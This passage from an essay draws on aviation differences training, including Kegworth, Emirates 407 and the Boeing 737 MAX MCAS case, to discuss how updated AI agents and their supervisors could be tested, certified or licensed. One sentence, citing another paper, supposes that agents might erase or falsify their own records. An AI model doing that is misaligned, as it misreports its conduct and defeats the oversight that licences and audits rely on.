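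Lyall and Wickens found a few instances of negative transfer, and more after the longer interval, but these were a small share of the many items they examined. They concluded that mixed fleet flying was "quite feasible" for this pair. Most of the trouble in the manoeuvres arose because the two aircraft had different procedures for an engine failure on takeoff, which led to different procedures for a missed approach, even with both engines running. Differing limits, such as the maximum crosswind and the height for disconnecting the autopilot, also caused confusion. They recommended making the procedures and limits the same, which would remove these differences without changing either aircraft or asking pilots to remember more.

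The differences tested were selected as dangerous, which makes the result more reassuring, since differences that looked harmless should cause fewer errors. Lyall and Wickens also remark that conventional statistical thresholds would have hidden many of the effects they found. A looser threshold lets in some false alarms, but in a search for hazards that is usually less serious than missing a real one. A study of the same size that reported "no significant difference" would therefore have been weak evidence of safety. The conclusion holds for two aircraft with a great deal in common and gives no assurance about a pair with less.

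Lyall and New (2005), in *Analysis Methods for Determining the Safety Consequences of Mixed-Fleet Flying*, describe a similar approach for the Boeing 767-400 and 777. They studied pilots over time to follow up weaknesses that could have critical consequences, and left minor ones to the design of procedures and training. A later paper, *Mixed-fleet flying in commercial aviation*, questions a common research method that treats the crew and the flight deck as a single thinking system. This method is awkward to apply when the crew moves to another aircraft.

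Industry opinion divides roughly along lines of interest, since manufacturers sell commonality and pilots bear the extra load. When cross-crew qualification was new, Boeing told Learmount and Phelan that there was no evidence that moving between types had ever caused a serious accident. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, opposes both cross-crew qualification and mixed fleet flying in *Mixed Fleet Flying* (2015), because variations in handling, layout, technology and procedures make it hard to stay highly competent. *The Common/Same Type Rating* (1989) raises another objection, that pursuing shared ratings can delay new technology, including technology that improves safety. Even an improvement such as a better display can lose the manufacturer the shared rating if it makes the aircraft different enough.

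Boeing's statement also depends on how investigators assign causes. An accident usually has several, and a habit carried over from another aircraft leaves no physical evidence. Two official reports show how difficult it can be to identify such a habit as a cause.

### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing away from London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelled burning. When asked which engine was at fault, the first officer began to say the left, then said the right. The captain told him to throttle back the right engine, which was working normally. The shaking stopped at once, which persuaded the crew that they had chosen correctly, and they shut the engine down. The damaged left engine lost power about 19 minutes after the blade broke, when the aircraft was close to the runway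 at East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

The official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes the pilots' training and experience. Both had qualified on the 737-300. Boeing's course for that aircraft had 12 days of instruction on its systems, followed by training in a full flight simulator. For the 737-400, they took a one-day differences course. The captain had more than 13,000 flying hours, but he had flown the 737-400 for only 23 hours and the first officer had flown it for 53.

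The differences course introduced a new engine display, which replaced the mechanical pointers of the older gauges with a short lit mark that moved around the outside of each dial. British Midland had no simulator with this display, so its pilots could not practise an engine failure on it before they carried passengers. The training was roughly what the FAA now calls Level B, although pilots might need to read the new display correctly within seconds.

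Trimble's team surveyed 120 pilots, over 90% of those in the UK who had used the display. Fewer than 10% had found converting to it difficult, and most thought it showed engine readings clearly. But 64% of British Midland's pilots and 39% of the others said it did not draw attention effectively to rapid changes. The survey took place months after the crash, which may have made British Midland's pilots more critical. Even so, it shows a weakness in asking pilots whether a transition was easy, because a display can be easy to get used to in normal flight and still fail to attract attention in an emergency.

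The captain's treatment of the vibration gauges looks more like negative transfer. The left engine's gauge should have gone to its maximum, but neither pilot remembered seeing a high reading. The captain said he rarely looked at these gauges because he thought they were unreliable. That was a fair opinion of earlier gauges, which gave so many false readings that operators removed them from several aircraft types. One of these was the DC-9, which he had flown until 1987. The gauges on the 737-300 and 737-400 were better, but his 737 training had not emphasized them. Comparing those two versions would not have caught the problem, because both had the improved gauges and his outdated belief came from earlier in his career.

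Trimble gives the cause as the shutdown of the wrong engine, followed by the failure of the damaged one, and lists five factors behind the crew's mistake:

- the combination of vibration, noise and smell was outside their training and experience
- they reacted too early, contrary to their training
- they did not take in the engine display before throttling back
- the shaking stopped when they did so
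- nobody told them about the flames that people in the cabin had seen coming from the left engine

The list includes neither the one-day course nor the missing simulator, so it would be wrong to say that investigators blamed the Kegworth accident on differences training. The first and third factors are consistent with that explanation, but the second is evidence against it, because the pilots had learned to identify a problem before acting. Some of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch's remedies addressed the equipment. It called for a standard method of testing, with ordinary airline pilots, how well new displays inform crews in normal and abnormal conditions, and for a feature that would alert crews when a vibration gauge reached its maximum.

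### Emirates flight 407, 2009

On 20 March 2009 an Emirates A340-500 was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai with 275 people on board. The first officer entered the takeoff weight into a laptop that calculated the takeoff speeds and engine power, but he typed 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The crew used the resulting figures, which were for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. When the first officer tried to raise the nose, the aircraft was too slow to fly. Its tail struck the runway, and the captain selected full power. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hitting a light and several antennae before it climbed away. The crew later landed safely.

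The airline had five checks that should have caught the error. In a busy cockpit, the pilots skipped a spoken comparison of two weights. Later, while reading from the flight plan, the first officer noticed the wrong figure, assumed he had miscopied it, and corrected it only on paper. The last check compared two computers' calculations of the same speed, based on the weight. The captain accepted results of 265 and 225 knots, possibly because both ended in a 5, although the permitted difference was 2 knots.

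The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) also examines why the crew did not notice that 262.9 tonnes was wrong. In the previous two months they had taken off at weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, so the figure was well within their usual range. The acceleration did not alert them either, because all four pilots on board thought it was normal for a heavy A340, and specifically for the A340-300, another version that the airline flew. The finding, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, was that mixed fleet flying exposed the crew to large variations and "adversely influenced" their ability to judge whether the calculated figures were reasonable.

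Mixed flying made an existing weakness worse, but the ATSB did not treat it as the origin of the accident. The agency considered a typing slip the most likely explanation for the wrong entry, and attributed the failure of the checks to distraction, missed procedures and the tendency to see an expected number. Even without mixed flying, crews experience varying acceleration because they use reduced engine power and fly from different runways with different loads. Similar errors had led to at least one serious event a year over two decades, across many airlines and aircraft types.

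In two earlier cases in the report, the crew's past experience may likewise have made a wrong number look right. The crew of a Boeing 747 used a takeoff weight of 247.4 tonnes instead of 347.4. The captain had recently come from the A340, on which the resulting speed for raising the nose would have been normal. At Shanghai in 2005, an A340 pilot entered the aircraft's weight without fuel instead of its takeoff weight. Everyone in that crew had once flown the Boeing 767, whose takeoff weight is similar to the figure he entered. The captain also believed the computer would catch such a mistake, as he had found on the 767.

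Emirates had strict conditions for mixed flying. Pilots needed at least three months and 150 hours on the A330 before taking the cross-crew course. They then had to complete 500 hours in their role and pass two consecutive checks before they could fly both types. When they first entered an A340-500 for a flight, they had to review how it differed from the airline's other Airbus aircraft. None of these requirements covered pilots' sense of a normal takeoff weight, and the rules in the United Arab Emirates contained no guidance on it.

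A differences table would probably miss the problem too. It can record that one aircraft is heavier than another, but the crew's difficulty came from flying both, and it grew over months of varied flights. An evaluation board that watches pilots for a few days is unlikely to see it. According to the ATSB, as quoted in PRISM, crews would need a separate sense of what is normal for each variant, and nobody had given them specific guidance on how to form one.

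## The Boeing 737 MAX and a difference left out of training

A crew's sense of a normal takeoff weight is hard to put in a differences table. The Boeing 737 MAX raises more serious doubts about whether differences can be listed, because training left out a flight-control function that Boeing had designed, named and tested.

Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017. Pilots of the previous generation, the 737 Next Generation (NG), qualified on it through a Level B computer-based course, without a simulator session. The course did not cover the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. Within two years, two MAX aircraft crashed after false sensor readings triggered MCAS, killing all 346 people on board.

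### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, called a high angle of attack, the engine housings add lift that tends to raise the nose. The control column then feels lighter to the pilot, which certification rules do not allow as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. According to Fortune (2020), MCAS was meant to make the MAX feel exactly like the NG to pilots.

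Boeing originally intended MCAS for steep, fast turns that airline pilots rarely fly. It activated only when it received two signals, a high angle of attack and a strong acceleration, and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests then revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, and in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The stabilizer has less effect in slower air, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the acceleration signal, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. If the pilots moved the stabilizer back with their electric switches, MCAS could reset and act again. The FAA (2021) identified the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

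### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors, which read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors. They included the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from manuals and training. The faulty repair, incomplete maintenance records, and the crew's difficulty in handling the emergency and communicating with each other were also factors, but were separate from Boeing's training decision. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim, which moves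 the stabilizer, and reached their destination. Pilots could therefore survive the fault without having heard of MCAS, but airlines could not rely on them to do so.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines instructions for handling unwanted stabilizer movement. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power. Even on that view, the accident shows that telling pilots about a procedure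 may not prepare them to carry it out.

Boeing assumed that a pilot could respond to an MCAS failure in about four seconds, the television station KTVQ reported. But during early development in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic, according to Fortune. Boeing had this evidence when it made MCAS stronger four years later.

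Better training would not have fixed the weak design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, blames a series of errors by Boeing and the FAA, including faulty engineering assumptions and weak oversight. Three separate failures are relevant to differences training: nobody disclosed MCAS to the people who needed to know about it, Boeing treated a training level as a design target, and regulators compared each new 737 with a recent predecessor.

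### The missing entry

MCAS escaped attention partly because of how Boeing described it. In 2013 Boeing employees considered presenting it as an extension of speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer, because a new function might lead to more certification and training work. The House committee calls this a plan to downplay MCAS. In March 2016, the same month Boeing approved the stronger version, a Boeing technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

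The Flight Standardization Board tested the move from the 737-800 to the MAX that July and August, using the T2 test for handling and the T3 test for the differences course. But the board did not know how far MCAS had expanded. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training officials about the change. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

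The deception was only part of the problem. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the expansion while the staff responsible for pilot training did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted by Reuters). Someone who read only some of these documents could miss how the pieces worked together. The panel also found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019) and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification plans properly (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

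The handling test was also poorly suited to finding MCAS. The system existed to remove unfamiliar handling, so a pilot in T2 would notice nothing while it worked. The important difference appeared when a sensor failed, so comparing two aircraft without faults could not reveal it. The board would have had to know about MCAS to ask for that failure in the test.

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737, in a draft from the second half of 2026, has a table of about 75 design differences between the 737-800 and the MAX 8, the first MAX version. The table now includes MCAS, at Level B for both training and checking, with a reference to special training. But the entry still has "No" under both flight characteristics and changed procedures. Those answers are defensible if MCAS works, but a reader who relied on those two columns would miss the one item linked to both crashes.

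The entries in the flight-characteristics column also depend on which aircraft the pilot is moving to. Five other flight-control functions, including electronically controlled spoilers, are marked "No" for a pilot moving to the MAX, but the corresponding entries are marked "Yes" for a pilot moving back to the 737-800, which lacks those functions. The FAA gives no reason for the difference, though there may be one. Filling in the column plainly requires judgement as well as a comparison of parts.

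An omission from an FAA report can also affect training outside the United States. Regulators without their own evaluation process have used these reports to justify training in their countries, according to the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019). The committee adds that manufacturers' own difference tables contain significantly more data than the FAA's. An airline could consult them, but a second table from the same manufacturer offers little protection if the manufacturer has decided not to draw attention to a function.

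### Level B as a design target

Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Level B training was a selling point because an airline with thousands of NG pilots could move them to the new aircraft after a computer course, without buying simulators or taking pilots off the schedule to use them.

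Southwest Airlines, a major customer, reportedly had a contract that required Boeing to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's NG pilots needed simulator training. Southwest's first order was for 150 MAX aircraft, so the clause could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone. This gave Boeing a direct financial interest in the result of a safety evaluation.

The House committee found that Level B was a design objective for the MAX and that Boeing rejected an indicator light for MCAS. It also describes pressure on airlines, including Lion Air, which considered giving its pilots simulator training for the MAX in 2017 before Boeing employees persuaded it that this was unnecessary.

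A manufacturer can reasonably aim for a low training level. The FAA encourages manufacturers to give related aircraft common characteristics, and a cockpit that works as pilots expect can prevent errors. But the level is useful to regulators because it measures how much a pilot has to learn. A manufacturer can lower it by removing a difference, or by adding a system that hides the difference and saying little about that system. The two approaches look alike on paper, but only removing the difference reduces what a pilot needs to know when something breaks.

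This failure would have remained even if Boeing had declared MCAS in full. After the crashes, when everyone knew about MCAS, the FAA evaluated revised software and published a draft that added the system to ground training. AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported that the draft still did not require a simulator session, so pilots would have been taught about the system without having to practice with it.

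If the FAA had required a simulator course in 2017 without knowing about the stronger MCAS, instructors would have had no reason to include an MCAS failure. Pilots might have practised engine failures and landings for several hours and still first encountered the critical difference with passengers on board.

### Twelve derivatives

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. According to the House committee, the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design and part of its fourth generation. For pilot training, Boeing compared the MAX with its immediate predecessor, the 737-800.

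Comparing an aircraft only with its predecessor can miss knowledge that was dropped in earlier generations. Manuals for early 737s described how to relieve a heavy load on the stabilizer when using the manual trim wheel: let the nose drop for a moment, turn the wheel while the load is lighter, and repeat. Boeing left the technique out of later manuals. A table comparing the MAX with the NG would have had no entry for it, because neither model's manuals described it. The Ethiopian crew needed to turn the wheel at high speed, though it is far from certain that the technique would have saved them so close to the ground.

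MCAS made the gap more serious because it increased the chance that pilots would need an old emergency skill, while each comparison covered only what was new. Developers who test an AI model only against the previous version can create the same gap.

The FAA's current table for the 737 lists a move from either of the two oldest generations to the MAX as "Not Evaluated". After more than half a century of derivatives, the FAA therefore has no grade for the difference between the original 737 and the newest one. Leaving the move ungraded is safer than adding up the grades of the intermediate steps, because a sum would imply that someone had evaluated the whole difference.

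### Simulator training and a new law

Boeing changed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. Its redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, does not activate if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. In September 2020, regulators and pilots from several countries tried out the software, checklists and training near London. According to AIN (2020), the FAA's draft training requirements that October included sessions in a full flight simulator, with a focus on stall recovery while MCAS is active. The final requirements followed in November.

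Pilots moving from the NG to the MAX must now complete training that the FAA labels Level E*. The asterisk marks a special course that every pilot must take before flying the MAX. In the simulator, they see MCAS activate, deal with a false high angle-of-attack reading during takeoff, and learn about a monitor that compares the two flight-control computers. Training must also cover how speed affects the force needed to turn the trim wheel. Pilots must practise stabilizer trim and runaway stabilizer procedures at least every 36 months.

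Surprisingly, the MAX keeps the same type rating as every other 737, even though Level E normally leads to a separate one. It is also surprising that the simulator exercises on MCAS are at Level A for checking, which means the FAA requires each pilot to do them but does not require a formal check of whether the pilot has mastered them.

The wider reforms came from the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system can fail if it can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, a description that closely fits MCAS. Manufacturers take a greater risk if they conceal such information, but they can't disclose a failure that nobody has thought of.

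The act also changed who takes part in board evaluations. The FAA had usually relied on US airline pilots, who did not represent the full range of skill and experience among future MAX pilots, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. Since December 2021, the FAA's policy has been to include less experienced and foreign airline pilots, but the policy does not specify how much experience they should have.

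The 2025 circular addresses the chain of derivatives with a rule that the base aircraft should expose the changes accumulated over the design's life. This gives a board grounds to reject a convenient comparison, but the circular does not require a direct test against the oldest version or the version most pilots currently fly.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA (2026) certified the shorter MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, crew alerts and engine anti-ice system. It certified the longer MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 act, including those on safety assessments and human factors.

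The draft board report sets these requirements for pilots:

| Move | Training/checking | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| NG to MAX | E*/B | T2 and T3 in 2016; revised training in September 2020 |
| MAX 8 to MAX 7 | A/A | T1 in May 2021 |
| MAX 8 to MAX 10 | A/A | T2/T3 handling evaluation in May and June 2026 |
| Original 737 or 737 Classic to MAX | Not evaluated | None |

A pilot who flies the MAX 8 can therefore qualify on either new version by reading about the differences. For the MAX 10, these include new landing gear, more doors, and a change in how far the electric trim can move the stabilizer. The trim change deserves attention after the MCAS accidents, but this time the board had pilots compare how the two aircraft handled before it accepted Level A.

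The board used eight pilots for the MAX 10: two FAA employees and six others with licences from the United States, Canada or Ireland. Their flying experience ranged from 2,600 to 35,000 hours. Keeping a record of this is an improvement, because the FAA has none for the pilots who evaluated earlier 737s. But the group included no one nearly as new to flying as the first officer on the Ethiopian flight, who had 361 hours.

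The board also followed convention in comparing the MAX 10 with the MAX 8, although the circular's rule on accumulated change was by then in place. The MAX 8 is a sensible base for pilots who already fly it, but pilots coming from the NG must combine two sets of differences. The draft records no test in a MAX 10 of the full change from the NG.

The MAX 10 also introduces an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which addresses false sensor readings and lets pilots silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. In 2022, Congress exempted the MAX from a rule requiring a more modern crew-alerting system, but made such improvements a condition. Boeing had argued that different alerting systems within one aircraft family would create risks for pilots who switched between models. Newly certificated 737s must have the improvements from October 2027, and airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October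 2029, as Ryan reports.

Until then, some pilots will fly MAX aircraft both with and without the new system. After a trial in a simulator without motion, the FAA found Level A training sufficient for pilots gaining the system. According to the draft's history section, the board did not evaluate the opposite move, from an aircraft with the system to one without it. Yet the table for moving from the MAX 10 back to the MAX 8, which is labelled as validated, grades the loss of the warning switches and sensor alerts at Level A. The FAA should resolve this before airlines rely on the grade, since a pilot under pressure may reach for a switch that is not there. Airlines may soon face the question in service. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026), in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, reported on 3 December that Canada's regulator expected to approve the aircraft within weeks,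 which would clear the first deliveries to WestJet.

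## Whether an updated agent resembles the pilot or the aircraft

In differences training, the pilot stays the same and the aircraft changes, so regulators can focus on what is new in the aircraft. When an AI agent is updated, it is less clear which part corresponds to the pilot and which to the aircraft. The shop with the refund agent might connect its existing model to a new payment system, or replace the model and keep the payment system. Either way, the employee who supervises the agent may have to relearn when to step in. Aviation has a parallel for each of these situations, but the parallels lead to different tests.

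### The same model with new tools

The closest match to a pilot changing aircraft is a model that stays the same while its tools or workplace change. Most of what the model can do lies in its parameters, the numbers set during training, and the change does not alter these, just as changing aircraft does not remove a pilot's skill. The operator can list what is new in the tool and can copy the FAA's T2 handling test by giving the model the new tool without extra instructions and observing how it performs.

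Negative transfer has a counterpart here. Suppose the old payment system took amounts in pence and the new one takes pounds. If the agent's stored notes still describe the old format, it may enter 2000 for a £20 refund and pay out £2,000. The danger comes from the similarity between the two forms, since a completely different layout would probably produce an error message.

An operator can give the model the text of a Level A handout at the start of every task, which is an advantage over a pilot, who can forget it. The model may still not follow the text, and the text can also disappear, because some agents revise their own instructions, skills and memory as they work. Shajari cites research that has identified a form of forgetting in the harness itself.

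A change in where an agent works can matter as much as a new tool. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that could become void if an agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, because users might delegate new kinds of task to it. Shajari points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent itself hasn't changed. If the shop starts selling jewellery, permission to refund any single item without approval becomes much riskier. An A320 pilot who starts flying across oceans is in a similar position.

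The line between model and tools is not fixed, however. Harness-Zero, one of the methods Shajari describes, takes behaviour from a particular harness and trains it into the model's parameters, so that the behaviour remains under a different harness. In the aviation analogy, part of the cockpit has become part of the pilot. An operator who records such an update as a change of harness would test the harness instead of the model.

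### A new model in the same job

When the supplier replaces the model, the agent keeps its name, tools and permissions, but a new model makes the decisions. This is more like putting a different pilot in the same seat. An airline would not credit the new pilot with the previous pilot's hours. Loading the old agent's memories into the new model is like handing over the logbook to the new pilot, who can read what happened on each flight but has not acquired the skill. Consistent with this comparison, Kang and colleagues found that three models with the same memories and rules broke those rules at different rates.

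If the comparison were exact, every new model would need the equivalent of T5, with a complete course and a full check. That is probably too strict for a minor revision, which may have far more in common with its predecessor than two pilots have with each other. But the comparison is also too lenient, because a newly hired pilot arrives with a licence and perhaps a type rating, both backed by a regulator's standards, and a new model has no equivalent. Its operator therefore cannot assume the basic competence that an airline can when it trains a new pilot on its own procedures.

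### The agent as a changed product

An operator could also drop the pilot from the comparison and treat the whole agent as a product. The developer is then like a manufacturer that wants to alter an approved aircraft. US law covers this in section 21.101 of the aviation regulations, known as the changed product rule. According to the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the manufacturer must normally show that the change, and every area it affects, meets the airworthiness standards in force on the date of the application. It may use older standards, though none older than those in the type certificate, where the FAA finds that:

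- the change is not significant
- the change does not affect the area in question
- meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical

A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. When deciding whether any other change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all previous relevant design changes.

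That last requirement is relevant to the premise that small steps do not add up unnoticed. The FAA introduced the current approach in 2000, when, by its account, manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more repeated changes to old ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says these changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product". But the rule is no guarantee, since it was already in force when the FAA approved the 737 MAX as a derivative of a 1960s design.

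The rule also spares the manufacturer from certifying the whole product again, but only if engineers can identify the areas that a change does not affect. They can often do this for an aircraft by tracing how its parts connect. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says they cannot do it for a neural network, because nobody can trace the network's weights back to the requirements it is supposed to meet. A developer who has retrained a model would therefore struggle to prove that any area is unaffected, especially as updates can have side effects far from their target.

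The test based on assumptions is easier to borrow. The shop might have approved its refund agent on the assumption that an employee would read the log every evening. If the employee leaves and nobody takes over, the approval should lapse, even if the agent hasn't changed since the shop tested it.

#### Requalifying a software tool

Aviation has a further procedure for qualifying software tools that engineers use to build or check other software. Such a tool does not run on the aircraft, but a fault in it could let an error into code that does. The standard for qualifying these tools is DO-330, and Zietsman (2026) sets out its three cases in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*. The agent examples in the table are illustrations.

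| What has changed | What happens to the tool's qualification | Comparable case for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the version, environment, requirements and supporting records are identical | It stands | A second branch of the shop installs an exact copy for the same work |
| Only the environment | It stands if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply | The shop moves its orders to a new database |
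| The tool itself | The applicant must requalify it, within a scope set by an analysis of the change's impact | The supplier replaces the model |

The applicant has the burden of proof, and the qualification lapses if they do not meet it. This is safer than the FAA's differences tables, under which pilots receive no training on a difference that nobody lists. Even a one-line edit can require requalification, because the test is whether the edit affects how the tool's output supports the safety case, not how large it is.

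Zietsman proposes applying DO-330 to the fixed text that governs an agent, such as its standing instructions, and not to the AI model, because a model's behaviour is statistical and the same input can produce different outputs. The text should state the conditions under which it expires, including a change of model. Developers often write instructions to suit the behaviour of a particular model. They might repeat a warning about fraud several times because the old model tended to overlook it. A new model that gives the warning more weight might then refuse honest customers when given the same text.

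### The supervisor as the pilot

The employee who supervises the agent is the only participant in a pilot's position, because this person has a memory and habits and now has to work with a changed machine. Differences training would need few changes to suit supervisors.

The classic evidence that supervisors need differences training comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer, which earned nothing after costs. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

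Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the errors after the update were a subset of the old ones, such as small blue squares only, and these workers' results improved. For others, the updated Marvin also made errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly. These workers did worse than they would have with the old version, because they kept trusting Marvin on objects where it had become unreliable.

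Bansal and colleagues measured this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one is right on 85, but only 72 of those 85 are among the original 80. Accuracy has risen by five points, but the compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.9, and the supervisor faces eight errors on cases the old version got right.

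They then trained pairs of simple models to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, although the new model was better overall every time. The updates were unusually drastic, since the old model had learned from 200 examples and the new one from 5,000, so the scores say little about a routine update today. The remedy is more durable. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the new model's training:

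total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ (lambda) makes the developer give up more overall accuracy to avoid new errors. As λ increased, developers could at first gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, fitted the penalty to individual users and improved the trade-off by about 20% on average, and by up to 300% for certain users.

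Later research has looked at training the supervisor instead of the model. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, the researchers replaced the agent with whichever of several ready-made versions best matched them. This usually helped, but in a group that accepted every update automatically, about a third of the updates either failed to improve the agent or made it worse across a wider set of grids. Other participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. Some watched both on the grid they had just corrected, and others on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

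When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who watched the familiar grid, which is worse than chance. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanation. People's comfort is a poor guide to whether a transition has worked, as it was with the engine display at Kegworth.

A short course for supervisors could therefore show them the cases on which the old and new agents disagree most, particularly those where the new one is worse. Finding these cases requires scoring both versions on the same work. The researchers knew the value of every ball in the grid game, but a shop would have to decide for itself which refunds were right. It could then also use the scores to decide whether to install the update at all. It would have to make that decision even if it trained its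 supervisors, just as an aircraft has to be certified even if its pilots are trained.

### License an operator or approve software?

People in medicine disagree about whether regulators should treat AI as an operator or as a product. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) favour licensing it, as regulators would an operator. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A general model is hard to assess as a single-purpose device because it can interpret test results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions.

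Their licensing process would resemble the stages of a doctor's career. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the AI would pass technical tests, work under supervision in selected hospitals, and then receive permission for particular tasks with particular patients. Each hospital could set narrower limits. A board could put the AI on probation, require a fix or revoke its licence. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar system in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that the AI should at least match the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and that the licence should last one or two years.

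*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that markets may also need a digital form of occupational licensing for agents outside medicine, in law, finance and critical infrastructure. It warns that without secure storage, agents might erase or falsify their records, which would undermine any licence based on experience.

Renewing a licence on a fixed schedule works poorly for software that changes often. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning the benchmarks every year. That interval may suit a doctor, whose skills usually change slowly, but an agent that receives a new model every two months would go through six versions between tests. A licensing system would need to require a new check after an update as well as on a set date.

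The FAA takes the opposite view in its roadmap, where one principle is to "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." This is partly because people who think of an AI as a colleague may hold it responsible for a mistake when the designer should answer for it. They may also expect it to fail as a person would and be unprepared when it fails differently. The FAA wants each new version of an AI that learned before deployment to go through safety assurance, however useful the data from the previous version's service.

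Shajari adds that professional controls work partly because people care about their careers and reputations, and agents do not respond to these incentives as people do. Fear of losing a licence may make a doctor more careful. Losing an AI's licence would hurt its developer, but the threat would not make the model itself more careful during a consultation.

The two camps differ less in practice than in what they call the AI. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, calls clinical AI a "provider" and rejects the term "device". But under the bill a company would hold the licence, carry insurance and name a person to answer to the regulator, so accountability would still rest where the FAA wants it. The licensing camp's main contribution is a way of testing that involves realistic cases, a period of supervision and permission for a limited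 range of work. A regulator could adopt all of this and still regard the AI as software.

### A trainee controller's exam for software

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues tried this combination in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, teaches new controllers the fundamentals in a five-month course based on the national regulator's requirements. The researchers rebuilt the course's practical exercises in a simulator that software agents could operate. Developers could use about 30 practice exercises as often as they liked, but the researchers kept the exam exercises hidden.

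The study tested two agents, neither of them a language model. Hawk follows rules derived largely from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches mathematically for efficient routes. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then considered the reports together and graded each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. One unsatisfactory grade meant failing the exam, as it does for a human trainee.

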